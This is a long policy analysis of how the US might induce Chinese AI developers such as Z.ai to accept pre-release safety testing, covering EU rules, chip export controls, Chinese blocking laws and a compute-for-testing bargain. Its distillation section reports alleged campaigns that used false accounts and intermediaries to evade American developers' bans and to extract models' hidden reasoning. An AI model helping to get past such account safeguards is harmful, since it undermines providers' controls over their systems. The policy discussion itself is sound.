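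The EU's AI Office now expects developers to have their documents ready and a representative in place, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, who has seen the requests. His firm, Prighter, sells representation in the EU to foreign developers, so he benefits if they take the duty to appoint a representative seriously.

### Who signed the code of practice

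Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes most of the leading American developers and none of the major Chinese ones:

| Developer | Position on the code |
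|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai | Not on the list |

Meta considered the code too restrictive and xAI accused the rest of it of "overreach", TechInformed reported in 2025. Refusing to sign does not exempt either company from the law, because a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. The same applies to the Chinese developers, which have apparently not explained their absence. They also did not sign a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) mentioned only one Chinese-owned company among that code's roughly 190 signatories, the computer maker Lenovo.

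The training summary is a better test of compliance than the code, because it is compulsory even for free open-source models. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin searched for the summaries in early August 2026 and found 39, only one of which came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Z.ai had apparently not published one for any GLM model. American developers' records were also incomplete. The lab found a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but not for another.

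MiniMax followed the European procedure quite closely. The summary from MiniMax (2026) lists a Singapore company as the provider of its M3 model and Prighter as the EU representative. It gives 1 June as the model's European release date and 22 July as the summary's last update. MiniMax seems to have finished the summary about seven weeks late, but eleven days before enforcement began. MiniMax's *Terms & Policy* describes the summary as support for customers who want to use the model in the EU.

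MiniMax had more to lose abroad than Z.ai. According to its stock market listing documents, it earned over 70% of its revenue outside China in the first nine months of 2025. This is consistent with the idea that foreign income makes a developer more cooperative, but one company is weak evidence. The summary was also easy to produce and did not require MiniMax to let anyone inspect a model. The lab gave most of the summaries it assessed about a C for transparency, so the Commission has not yet obtained much information even from companies that comply.

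No Chinese developer is publicly known to have been fined or restricted under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Meanwhile, European businesses have been adopting Chinese models, which makes a restriction more expensive for Europe. Huxiu cites reports that some businesses use GLM-5.2 and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

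Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved much faster than the Commission. On 28 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world, the Garante wrote to two DeepSeek companies in Hangzhou and Beijing. It gave them 20 days to say what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China.

The companies answered within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. This argument was weak because the EU's data protection law covers companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, and Italians had been downloading the app from their national app stores. The Garante called the reply completely unsatisfactory. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

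DeepSeek remained available in Italy after the order. The app had disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores the day before, but people who had installed it could often keep using it, and DeepSeek's website was still reachable. The model's weights stayed on Hugging Face, and other companies continued to host them. The Garante had little reason to pursue those copies, because a model on an Italian company's own server does not send anyone's data to DeepSeek.

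OpenAI had reacted differently when the Garante issued a similar order against ChatGPT in March 2023. It blocked Italian users itself, changed its privacy information and age checks, and returned after about four weeks. OpenAI wanted paying customers across Europe and could expect other regulators to follow Italy. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so the company lost almost no income when new Italian users could not install it.

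DeepSeek did cooperate when a regulator asked for less. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case because the company did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot could invent false information. DeepSeek offered better warnings, and the authority closed the case in January 2026 without a fine. South Korea's privacy regulator also had some success. It suspended new downloads in February 2025, and the app returned in late April after DeepSeek appointed a local representative and revised its privacy policy.

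The Garante has apparently issued neither a fine nor a final decision in its own case. DeepSeek never publicly accepted that the order was valid, but its dealings with the competition authority undermine its original claim that it did not operate in Italy. The Italian warnings and the Korean changes required little of DeepSeek and exposed no trade secrets, so they are weak evidence that it would hand over an unreleased model.

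### How GLM compares

| | Audit inspections | EU AI Act | Italy and DeepSeek | GLM and an American test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at stake | Access to American investors for over 200 companies | European sales, large for MiniMax but unknown for most | Almost none from a free app | Probably small, but growing |
| Ease of exclusion | Easy: exchanges stop the trading | Easy for hosts, hard for downloads | App stores only | Easy for hosts, hard for downloads |
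| Secrecy of what officials inspect | High for some clients' papers | Low for summaries, high for private weights | Moderate: how the company handles data | None for public weights, high for unreleased models and training records |
| Home government's stance | Refused, then negotiated | No agreement on access | No agreement on access | Undecided |

GLM's revenue is closer to that of DeepSeek's free app than to that of the companies that faced delisting. Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong, so Congress could not threaten to remove it from an American exchange. Z.ai does have more to lose than DeepSeek had in Italy, because it earns money from subscriptions and a revenue share from AWS. MiniMax's behaviour suggests that such revenue could matter once foreign sales make up a large part of the business. Even then, Z.ai might produce documents but refuse to hand over a model before release.

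Exclusion would work better against GLM than it did against DeepSeek in Italy, because an American rule could also cover hosts and business users. But it could not be as effective as the audit law, which leaves a delisted company no way to sell its shares on the New York exchange. A programmer who loses access to GLM on Bedrock can still download the model or use a host abroad.

GLM models vary most in how secret they are. CAISI can inspect published weights without consent, which the PCAOB needed for every working paper. Unreleased weights are more sensitive than most audit papers because they are the product itself, not a record of past transactions. A foreign agency that received them could copy them before Z.ai had earned anything from them. The audit protocol's read-only arrangement suggests a solution in which American testers would run the model on servers that neither side could copy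 from, perhaps in a third country.

The Chinese government's stance may matter more than the other three points. The auditors could not admit American inspectors until Beijing changed its position, which it did to protect companies it wanted to keep on American exchanges. MiniMax published its summary without any known agreement between governments, probably because the document contained nothing that Beijing wanted to hide. A test of an unreleased GLM model would be more like the audit inspections, so Z.ai's managers might have to refuse it even if agreeing would be profitable.

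## Chips, cloud computing and distillation as leverage

Shutting GLM out of the American market threatens Z.ai's sales there, which are probably small. The United States also has some control over what Z.ai needs to build its models: advanced chips and, if American officials are right, the outputs of American models. So far it has used that control to slow Chinese developers, whether or not they submit to tests.

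### How American rules cover chips made abroad

Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and other companies in Asia build them into servers. American export rules still apply because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made product if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and most chip designers use American software, so a chip can fall under the rule even if it has no American parts.

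Each version of the rule adds a second test, usually about the buyer or the destination. In 2020 the Commerce Department wrote a version for Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. Later versions cover advanced computing chips in general. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, extended the approach to chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The version for computing chips now applies wherever a chip is going, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A covered chip doesn't always need a licence, but BIS can require one.

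TSMC obeys American rules because it can't run its factories without American machines, parts and software. The United States has no such hold over Z.ai. But TSMC can still be deceived. According to the House Select Committee on China, TSMC made nearly three million chip components for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that passed them on to Huawei. TSMC then faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

The rule is much harder to enforce inside China. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. By that interpretation, a Chinese developer may need American permission to use a Chinese chip in Beijing. The United States has no practical way to enforce this against a company that buys nothing from the United States.

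### Renting chips outside China

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in a data centre abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ByteDance reportedly used about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through another company.

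A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a chip will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and it also covers anyone who resells the chips or later starts using them this way.

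"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,840. The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*.

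That is enough for useful work but not for training a new flagship model. At 40% of their top speed, which is typical, 750 H100s would need about nine months to repeat the initial training of GLM-5. A run four times as large, which GLM-5.5 may require, would take nearly three years. Renting small amounts in many places wouldn't help much, because chips in a training run must exchange data constantly and the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because separate machines can generate the practice answers, so Z.ai could probably continue some of its later training this way.

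The rule puts pressure on foreign data centres by threatening their future supply of chips. Even a Malaysian operator with no American office or bank account will want more chips from Nvidia. In May, BIS (2026) had told foreign data centres that they could keep using the chips they already had. Now a data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

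BIS also restored or added licence requirements for shipments to many countries where it sees a high risk of smuggling, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying American companies are exempt in those five. The changes soon led Nvidia to ask partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot also cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

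Because the rule applies to exports, it apparently doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. The Select Committee had asked for separate restrictions on those centres, and for a Remote Access Security Act that would let BIS control cloud access directly. BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

### Is GLM-5.5 late because of the rule?

Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). One of them partly blamed American safeguards against distillation for the delay. One person also said the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

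Z.ai's own timetable was more optimistic. When it released GLM-5.4, four days after the rule took effect, its management reportedly still expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December. The only delay so far is therefore a few weeks, and the longer one is an anonymous source's prediction. The rule can hardly have caused much of the first delay, because a model due in November should have been nearly finished by the 19th. But data centres may have become reluctant earlier, since the industry had long expected the rule.

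There are several other possible explanations:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on overseas chips | An insider expects a delay into 2027 | The rule came too late to explain the missed November date |
| Safeguards against distillation | An insider names them as a partial cause | Nobody outside Z.ai can check how much it relied on American outputs |
| Size of the model | About three trillion parameters, four times the present base | Z.ai knew the size when it chose the date |
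| Demand from customers | Z.ai reported a shortage of computing in March | It has since raised prices and billions of dollars |
| Safety work | Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 | This delayed the weights more than the launch on Z.ai's own service |

Z.ai built GLM-5.4 by reusing the GLM-5 base and running some of its layers twice, which takes much less compute than training a new base. This is only weak evidence that Z.ai is short of chips, because a company saving its chips for a larger model might do the same.

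Z.ai also depends less on foreign data centres than Moonshot. It has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. In January 2026 it announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei chips, although that model is tiny compared with GLM-5.5. Moonshot rents its training capacity abroad, and The Information reported that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Kimi K3. If Moonshot lost access to them completely, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more.

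Chinese chips can't yet replace everything Chinese developers rent. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and the Select Committee compares the best of them to the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Z.ai has to compete for that supply with much larger companies. The November rule will probably slow GLM if it stays in force, but the missed date in November is poor evidence of that.

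### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets a developer learn from a stronger model without repeating all the work that went into it. Companies often distill their own models, or other companies' models with permission. The dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly used false accounts or intermediaries to get around American developers' terms and bans.

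In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, but not Z.ai. The News International reports that by September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Constantin puts Moonshot's share at more than 23 million, which would leave most of the total to the other two. OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. The September advisory from American security agencies also claimed that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens.

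Moonshot has denied copying Anthropic's Fable model, and the Chinese embassy rejected the advisory's allegations. The best evidence for those allegations is in the American companies' account records, which could show similar questions sent in bulk from thousands of accounts with shared payment details. Outsiders can't examine these records, and the companies that hold them compete with the accused developers. Public evidence is weaker. For example, a Chinese model sometimes calls itself Claude, but its developer might have collected Claude's writing from the internet by accident.

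The amount of text is weak evidence either way. Even ten billion tokens would be only about 0.035% of the 28.5 trillion that Z.ai used for the initial training of GLM-5, so Z.ai can't have built the model mainly by copying. But later training uses far less text, and good worked examples are especially valuable there. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement to that later stage, which is equally consistent with distillation and better reinforcement learning. Distillation doesn't easily explain GLM-5.3's largest gain, in exploiting security flaws, because leading American models often refuse to demonstrate that skill.

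The News International reports that researchers at DeepSeek, one of the developers accused of distillation, privately put their lag behind the best American models at three to six months and expected it to reach nine months if they lost all access to distillation. If that is right, distillation saves a Chinese developer several months but doesn't account for most of its ability. Amodei argued similarly in his July post for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not past them.

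American developers have responded by detecting and blocking suspicious accounts more strictly. The White House promised in April to help them share information and spot unauthorised copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). These measures seem to be having some effect, since a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that they had slowed its work. But Moonshot then began distilling models from Google and Meta. Distillers can move to whichever American company is least careful about blocking them, or to open-weight models, whose use nobody can monitor.

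### What a conditional offer would look like

None of these measures gives Z.ai a reason to submit a model for testing. The November rule depends on where a company is headquartered, and its stated aim is to "undermine the ability" of such companies to train advanced models on American chips. Even if a GLM model passed every American test, Z.ai would still be unable to rent more than 750 H100s, and American developers would presumably keep blocking its accounts.

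The government sometimes attaches conditions to chip exports. A January 2026 rule lets BIS consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Sellers must meet conditions on supply, customer screening and remote access, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. None of the conditions appears to concern the safety of the models that customers will train. BIS still presumes that it will refuse exports to Chinese companies' sites outside China (Federal Register, 2026), so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore.

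An offer to Z.ai could use the licence that the November rule already requires. Its terms might be:

- BIS licenses a data centre in a third country to serve Z.ai above the threshold, up to a fixed limit.
- Z.ai gives CAISI access to each model it trains there before release, on servers from which neither side can copy the weights.
- If CAISI finds a serious danger, Z.ai fixes it before publishing the weights.
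- The licence lasts six months, and BIS renews it only if Z.ai has kept to the terms.

BIS could probably do this without a new law, though it would also have to make an exception to Zhipu's Entity List status. Renting out chips suits such a bargain better than selling them, because Z.ai could break its promise and keep chips already delivered to Beijing, whereas a data centre operator can cut off its access the same day. The operator could also tell BIS how much computing Z.ai had used, which would make it harder to train a large model there in secret.

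The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much the offer would need to be worth. Let *G* be the extra profit that Z.ai expects from the additional computing, and suppose that it gets the computing only if its models pass. Z.ai gains by submitting if:

***q*(*pV* + *B* + *G*) > *C* + *H***

With the same numbers as before, *G* must exceed about $14.4 million for Z.ai to submit. Renting 5,000 B200s for a year at an assumed $4 an hour each would cost about $175 million. If the same work cost 10% more on Chinese chips, the licence would save Z.ai about $17.5 million, so the company would submit. If the licence required Z.ai to submit and fix problems, but not to pass the first time, a *G* of about $10.1 million would be enough.

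The amount is plausible because Z.ai spends far more on developing models than it earns from Americans. It spent over $280 million on research and development in the first half of 2026. A developer that gives away its weights may have few American sales to lose, but it still needs chips, so an offer of computing power could persuade companies that the threat of losing the American market wouldn't. Altman's idea of using access to frontier models as leverage follows the same logic.

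### The risk of strengthening a rival

The obvious objection is that Z.ai would use the computing to catch up. In the example, 5,000 B200s could complete a training run the size assumed for GLM-5.5 in about ten weeks. The Select Committee quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association on foreign chips: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." The committee adds that every chip sent to China uses memory and factory capacity that American companies also need. Chips that Z.ai rented in a third country would use the same scarce supply.

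Testing wouldn't remove this problem. Z.ai could submit everything it trained in Singapore, while its Chinese chips, no longer needed for GLM, could be used for work that CAISI would never see, including the secret military models that Amodei fears. Amodei therefore wants to keep powerful chips from China as well as require safety tests. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it shares the danger. If he is right, the United States could get some testing without giving up any chips, but only for risks that Beijing already wants to reduce.

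The case for an offer is stronger if the present advantage won't last. EconoTimes suggests that tighter limits may push Chinese developers towards domestic chips and more efficient training, and Z.ai's new data centre is a sign of this. Once the company can train its flagship models at home, access to American chips will be worth much less to it, and the United States will have lost its leverage without getting any tests in return. Supporters of strict controls would answer that the delay matters more, because it would keep Chinese developers further behind in the meantime.

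A smaller offer would reduce both the danger and the incentive. The US government could set the limit just high enough to make submitting worthwhile, or restrict the licence to running finished models for customers. That restriction would ease Z.ai's capacity shortage without directly giving it another training cluster, although Z.ai could again move its own chips from serving customers to training. Moonshot would probably accept less favourable terms than Z.ai, because it has no comparable data centre of its own and needs foreign capacity sooner.

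Z.ai would also have to trust the United States to keep its side of the bargain. BIS issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026. A company planning a months-long training run could reasonably worry that a new official might cancel its licence halfway through. Congress could make the offer more credible by writing it into law, but the Select Committee recommends restricting chips and cloud access further, with no exception for a developer that agrees to tests.

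## How China and other governments would respond

Even if an American offer made testing worthwhile for Z.ai, the company might need Beijing's permission to accept. Chinese law limits what companies may give foreign authorities, and Beijing tightened those limits several times in 2026. Allied governments are less likely to forbid cooperation, but an American order against Anthropic in June gave them reason to question how Washington would use a testing power.

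### What Beijing could forbid

Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) bars anyone in China from giving data stored there "to any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without official approval. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company up to RMB 5 million (about $740,000), revoke its business licence, and fine the managers responsible up to RMB 500,000.

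This law has no practical effect on published GLM weights, because CAISI downloads them from Hugging Face without Z.ai handing anything over. An unreleased model on a server in Beijing is data on any ordinary reading, and so are training logs and internal test results. CAISI is less clearly a law enforcement body, since it tests models and punishes nobody, and a private self-regulatory organisation is even less like a court or a police force. But Chinese officials seem to take a broad view of what counts as law enforcement. In May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*, they cited the data rules against the European Commission, which was investigating subsidies. They would probably view an American body that could shut GLM out of the market in much the same way.

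Article 36 covers only data stored in China, so Z.ai might train a model abroad and have it tested there. Outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 make this harder. Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* explains that the rules extend China's technology-export controls to transfers made as part of an overseas investment, such as sending a model to a new subsidiary in Singapore.

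China also has blocking laws, which forbid compliance with certain foreign measures. The first is the Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), which protects a Chinese company's "normal economic, trade and related activities with a third State (or region)". These rules would not apply to an American law on what Z.ai supplies to Americans, because no third state is involved. They might apply if Washington pressed Mistral to stop serving GLM-5.4 to Europeans. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that the ministry first used the rules against American sanctions on 2 May 2026, when it ordered Chinese companies not to comply with measures against five refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil.

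A State Council decree of April 2026 has no such limit. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, officials consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. Once they publicly declare a measure improper, "No organization or individual may execute or assist in executing such measures", though a Chinese company can apply for an exemption. If Beijing made such a declaration about an American test, the ban would cover handing over unreleased weights, training records or even a completed questionnaire.

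The decree also lets officials punish foreigners who help. According to Reed Smith, officials can put them on a Malicious Entity List, refuse them visas, freeze their assets in China and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. These penalties would matter a great deal to a private testing company with Chinese customers, but very little to a CAISI employee who never travels to China.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 endangers hosts more than testers. It forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory restrictions that a foreign state imposes on Chinese citizens or organisations. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) describes a case in which a Singaporean shipping company refused to deliver a cargo because of foreign sanctions on a Chinese party. The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered the company to pay compensation, even though Singaporean law governed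 the contract. If Amazon dropped GLM after a failed test, Z.ai could try the same argument against Amazon's business in China. The argument would be weaker if the American rule applied equally to American and French models, because Z.ai would have to show that the rule was discriminatory.

### Export controls on AI models

China's controls on technology exports may be the most important of these laws. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under restrictions. In CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), one ground for listing a technology is "to safeguard national security, the public interest, or public morality". The July 2025 revision added methods for making batteries but nothing on language models.

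On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, to its export controls. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It targets top-ranked foundation models, according to the title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), and these would very probably include GLM. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws. American testers are most interested in these abilities.

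The draft doesn't end open releases, but developers must register certain exports in advance while the final catalogue is pending. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Z.ai, which was not one of the two, has since held back the weights of GLM-5.4, citing safety, though registration may also have played a part. But Mistral already runs GLM-5.4 on European servers, so Z.ai was evidently able to send at least one copy abroad.

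The laws would affect an American test in different ways:

| Law | Published weights | Unreleased weights in China | Training and test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | No effect | Approval needed if the tester counts as law enforcement | Same as for unreleased weights |
| Blocking rules of 2021 | Only if a third country is involved | Only if a third country is involved | Only if a third country is involved |
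| Decree of April 2026 | No effect on a download | Banned once officials declare the test improper | Banned once officials declare the test improper |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Could expose hosts that drop the model | Little effect | Little effect |
| Export catalogue with the October draft | Registration before release | Registration or a licence | Controlled if they reveal restricted technology |

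Under the draft, the safest test for Z.ai would therefore be one through its API, although that is the least useful to testers. Testers would learn more by running the model on a neutral server in a third country, but Z.ai would first have to export the weights.

Executives also risk personal penalties. According to CMS, since 15 September 2026 officials have been able to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break technology-export rules and may have endangered industrial or technological security. This may deter the managers of a company that wants foreign customers and investors more than the fines do. It would add to *H*, the cost at home in the earlier example.

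### Two European investigations that Beijing blocked

China has already used the April decree twice against a foreign regulator. The first case concerned Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024, European Commission officials searched its Polish and Dutch offices for evidence of unfair subsidies and demanded employees' emails, many of which were stored on servers in China. Nuctech argued that Chinese law prevented it from complying. The EU courts in effect ruled that a company operating in Europe must hand over records its European offices can access, as Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash* (2026) recounts.

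On 15 May 2026, China's Ministry of Justice declared the investigation improper and forbade anyone to assist it. Its spokesperson objected to demands for "broad and unnecessary information located within China". The Ministry of Commerce complained that the Commission had also compelled Chinese banks to cooperate. In the second case, on 19 August, the Ministry of Justice blocked a similar investigation into JD.com, an online retailer that wanted to buy the German company Ceconomy (Xinhua, *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful*, 2026).

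Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, points out that EU law still requires a company to comply when its home government forbids it. A company under one of these orders can therefore comply with both Chinese and EU law only if Beijing exempts it. If it withholds information, the Commission can assume the worst about what is missing. In a case around 2010 about Chinese paper, Chinese banks would not release their loan files, so the Commission used much higher foreign interest rates to calculate the subsidy. The paper companies challenged this in the EU courts and lost.

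American courts have been somewhat more willing to consider foreign law. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French blocking law did not stop an American judge from ordering a French manufacturer to produce documents, but that judges should weigh the foreign state's interests. In 2021 an appeals court threw out a judgment of about $148 million against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices. Z.ai might use that decision to resist a fine, but it would help little against exclusion, because a regulator doesn't have to find anyone at fault to refuse to clear a model it hasn't tested.

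Nuctech and JD.com both wanted business in Europe, so Beijing evidently doesn't accept that a company must meet every demand from regulators in a foreign market. But it objected mainly to the search for information inside China. MiniMax published its training summary under the EU's AI Act two months after the Nuctech notice, apparently without any trouble from the authorities. An American test of a finished model would fall somewhere between the MiniMax and Nuctech cases, and a demand for Z.ai's training records would be much closer to the Nuctech case.

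### China's own test before launch

Beijing would find it awkward to object to pre-launch testing in principle, because it has required something similar since August 2023. Article 17 of China's rules on generative AI requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before opening the services to the public. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

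A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025, sets out how companies should prepare. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit keeps developers from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

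American companies could in theory file too, but they would have to train a model to give the government's answers on Chinese politics. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Foreign companies that want AI features there usually work with a Chinese developer, as Apple did when it chose Alibaba's models for iPhones sold in China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Chinese regulators can also have it blocked at the network level.

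Graylin and Rosenwasser use this record to answer the common American argument that regulation at home would give the lead to an unregulated China. American negotiators could also cite it to Beijing, and fairly reply that if China may require a chatbot to pass a test before Chinese people use it, the United States may do the same for Americans. The two rules would be much alike for Z.ai's own website and API.

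The comparison is less convincing for open weights. China's rules apply to services for the public, so a company can use an unfiled model internally, and researchers are exempt. Thomas's registry would also cover an American company's internal use. The tests have different purposes, too. The Chinese questions mostly measure what a model will say, while CAISI measures what it can do, such as break into a network, so a GLM model could pass either test and fail the other.

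Hogue-Spears (2026) argues in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that China could add tests of hacking and autonomy to its existing filing without a new legal theory. Chinese regulators already collect information on training data and safety controls, and official guidance from September 2025 lists loss of control as a risk. If China added these tests, an American test would be much more like China's own, and Z.ai would already have done part of the work it required.

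### Beijing's positions in 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others in June and early July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). They were worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China, so they seem very unlikely to invite the NSA to examine an unreleased GLM model.

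The same report describes a proposal from a May meeting of Chinese legal experts. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. Later in July, the Financial Times reported that officials were considering banning foreign downloads of the most advanced weights while still allowing online access. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) notes that companies warned this would limit their growth abroad. The October draft, with its registration system, looks like a compromise.

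A Chinese ban on exporting weights would stop new versions of GLM at the source, before they reach American computers, which no American rule can do. CAISI could also no longer test those versions without permission.

China's government has publicly supported both openness and control. In March a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China encourages open source to make AI more accessible. On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI needed monitoring and emergency response systems to keep it "always under human control", according to Hogue-Spears. An American safety test would be compatible with that aim, but Xi did not endorse one.

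Official reactions to American restrictions have been sharper. After American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "AI hegemony" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026). In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" but announced no specific ones, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It also said that Chinese AI companies serve users worldwide while "abiding by the laws of host countries", a statement Z.ai could cite if it chose to take an American test. Both of the ministry's statements responded to measures against Chinese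 companies, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a test that applied to all developers.

Commentary in state media goes further than the ministry but doesn't commit the government to anything. Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who call a possible ban a sign of American fear and predict that it would be unenforceable. Chinese academics have looked more closely at testing itself. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that the compulsory tests Amodei wants would demand little more of Anthropic, which already does similar work, but would burden start-ups and open-source developers. If officials share this view, they may regard even a neutral test as protection for American companies.

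Beijing might also object to the offer of computing power in exchange for tests. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials discouraged their own developers from buying it, in order to create demand for Chinese chips.

### The June order against Anthropic

Allied governments have little reason to protect Z.ai, but an American rule for all countries would also cover their own developers. These governments trusted Washington less after 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

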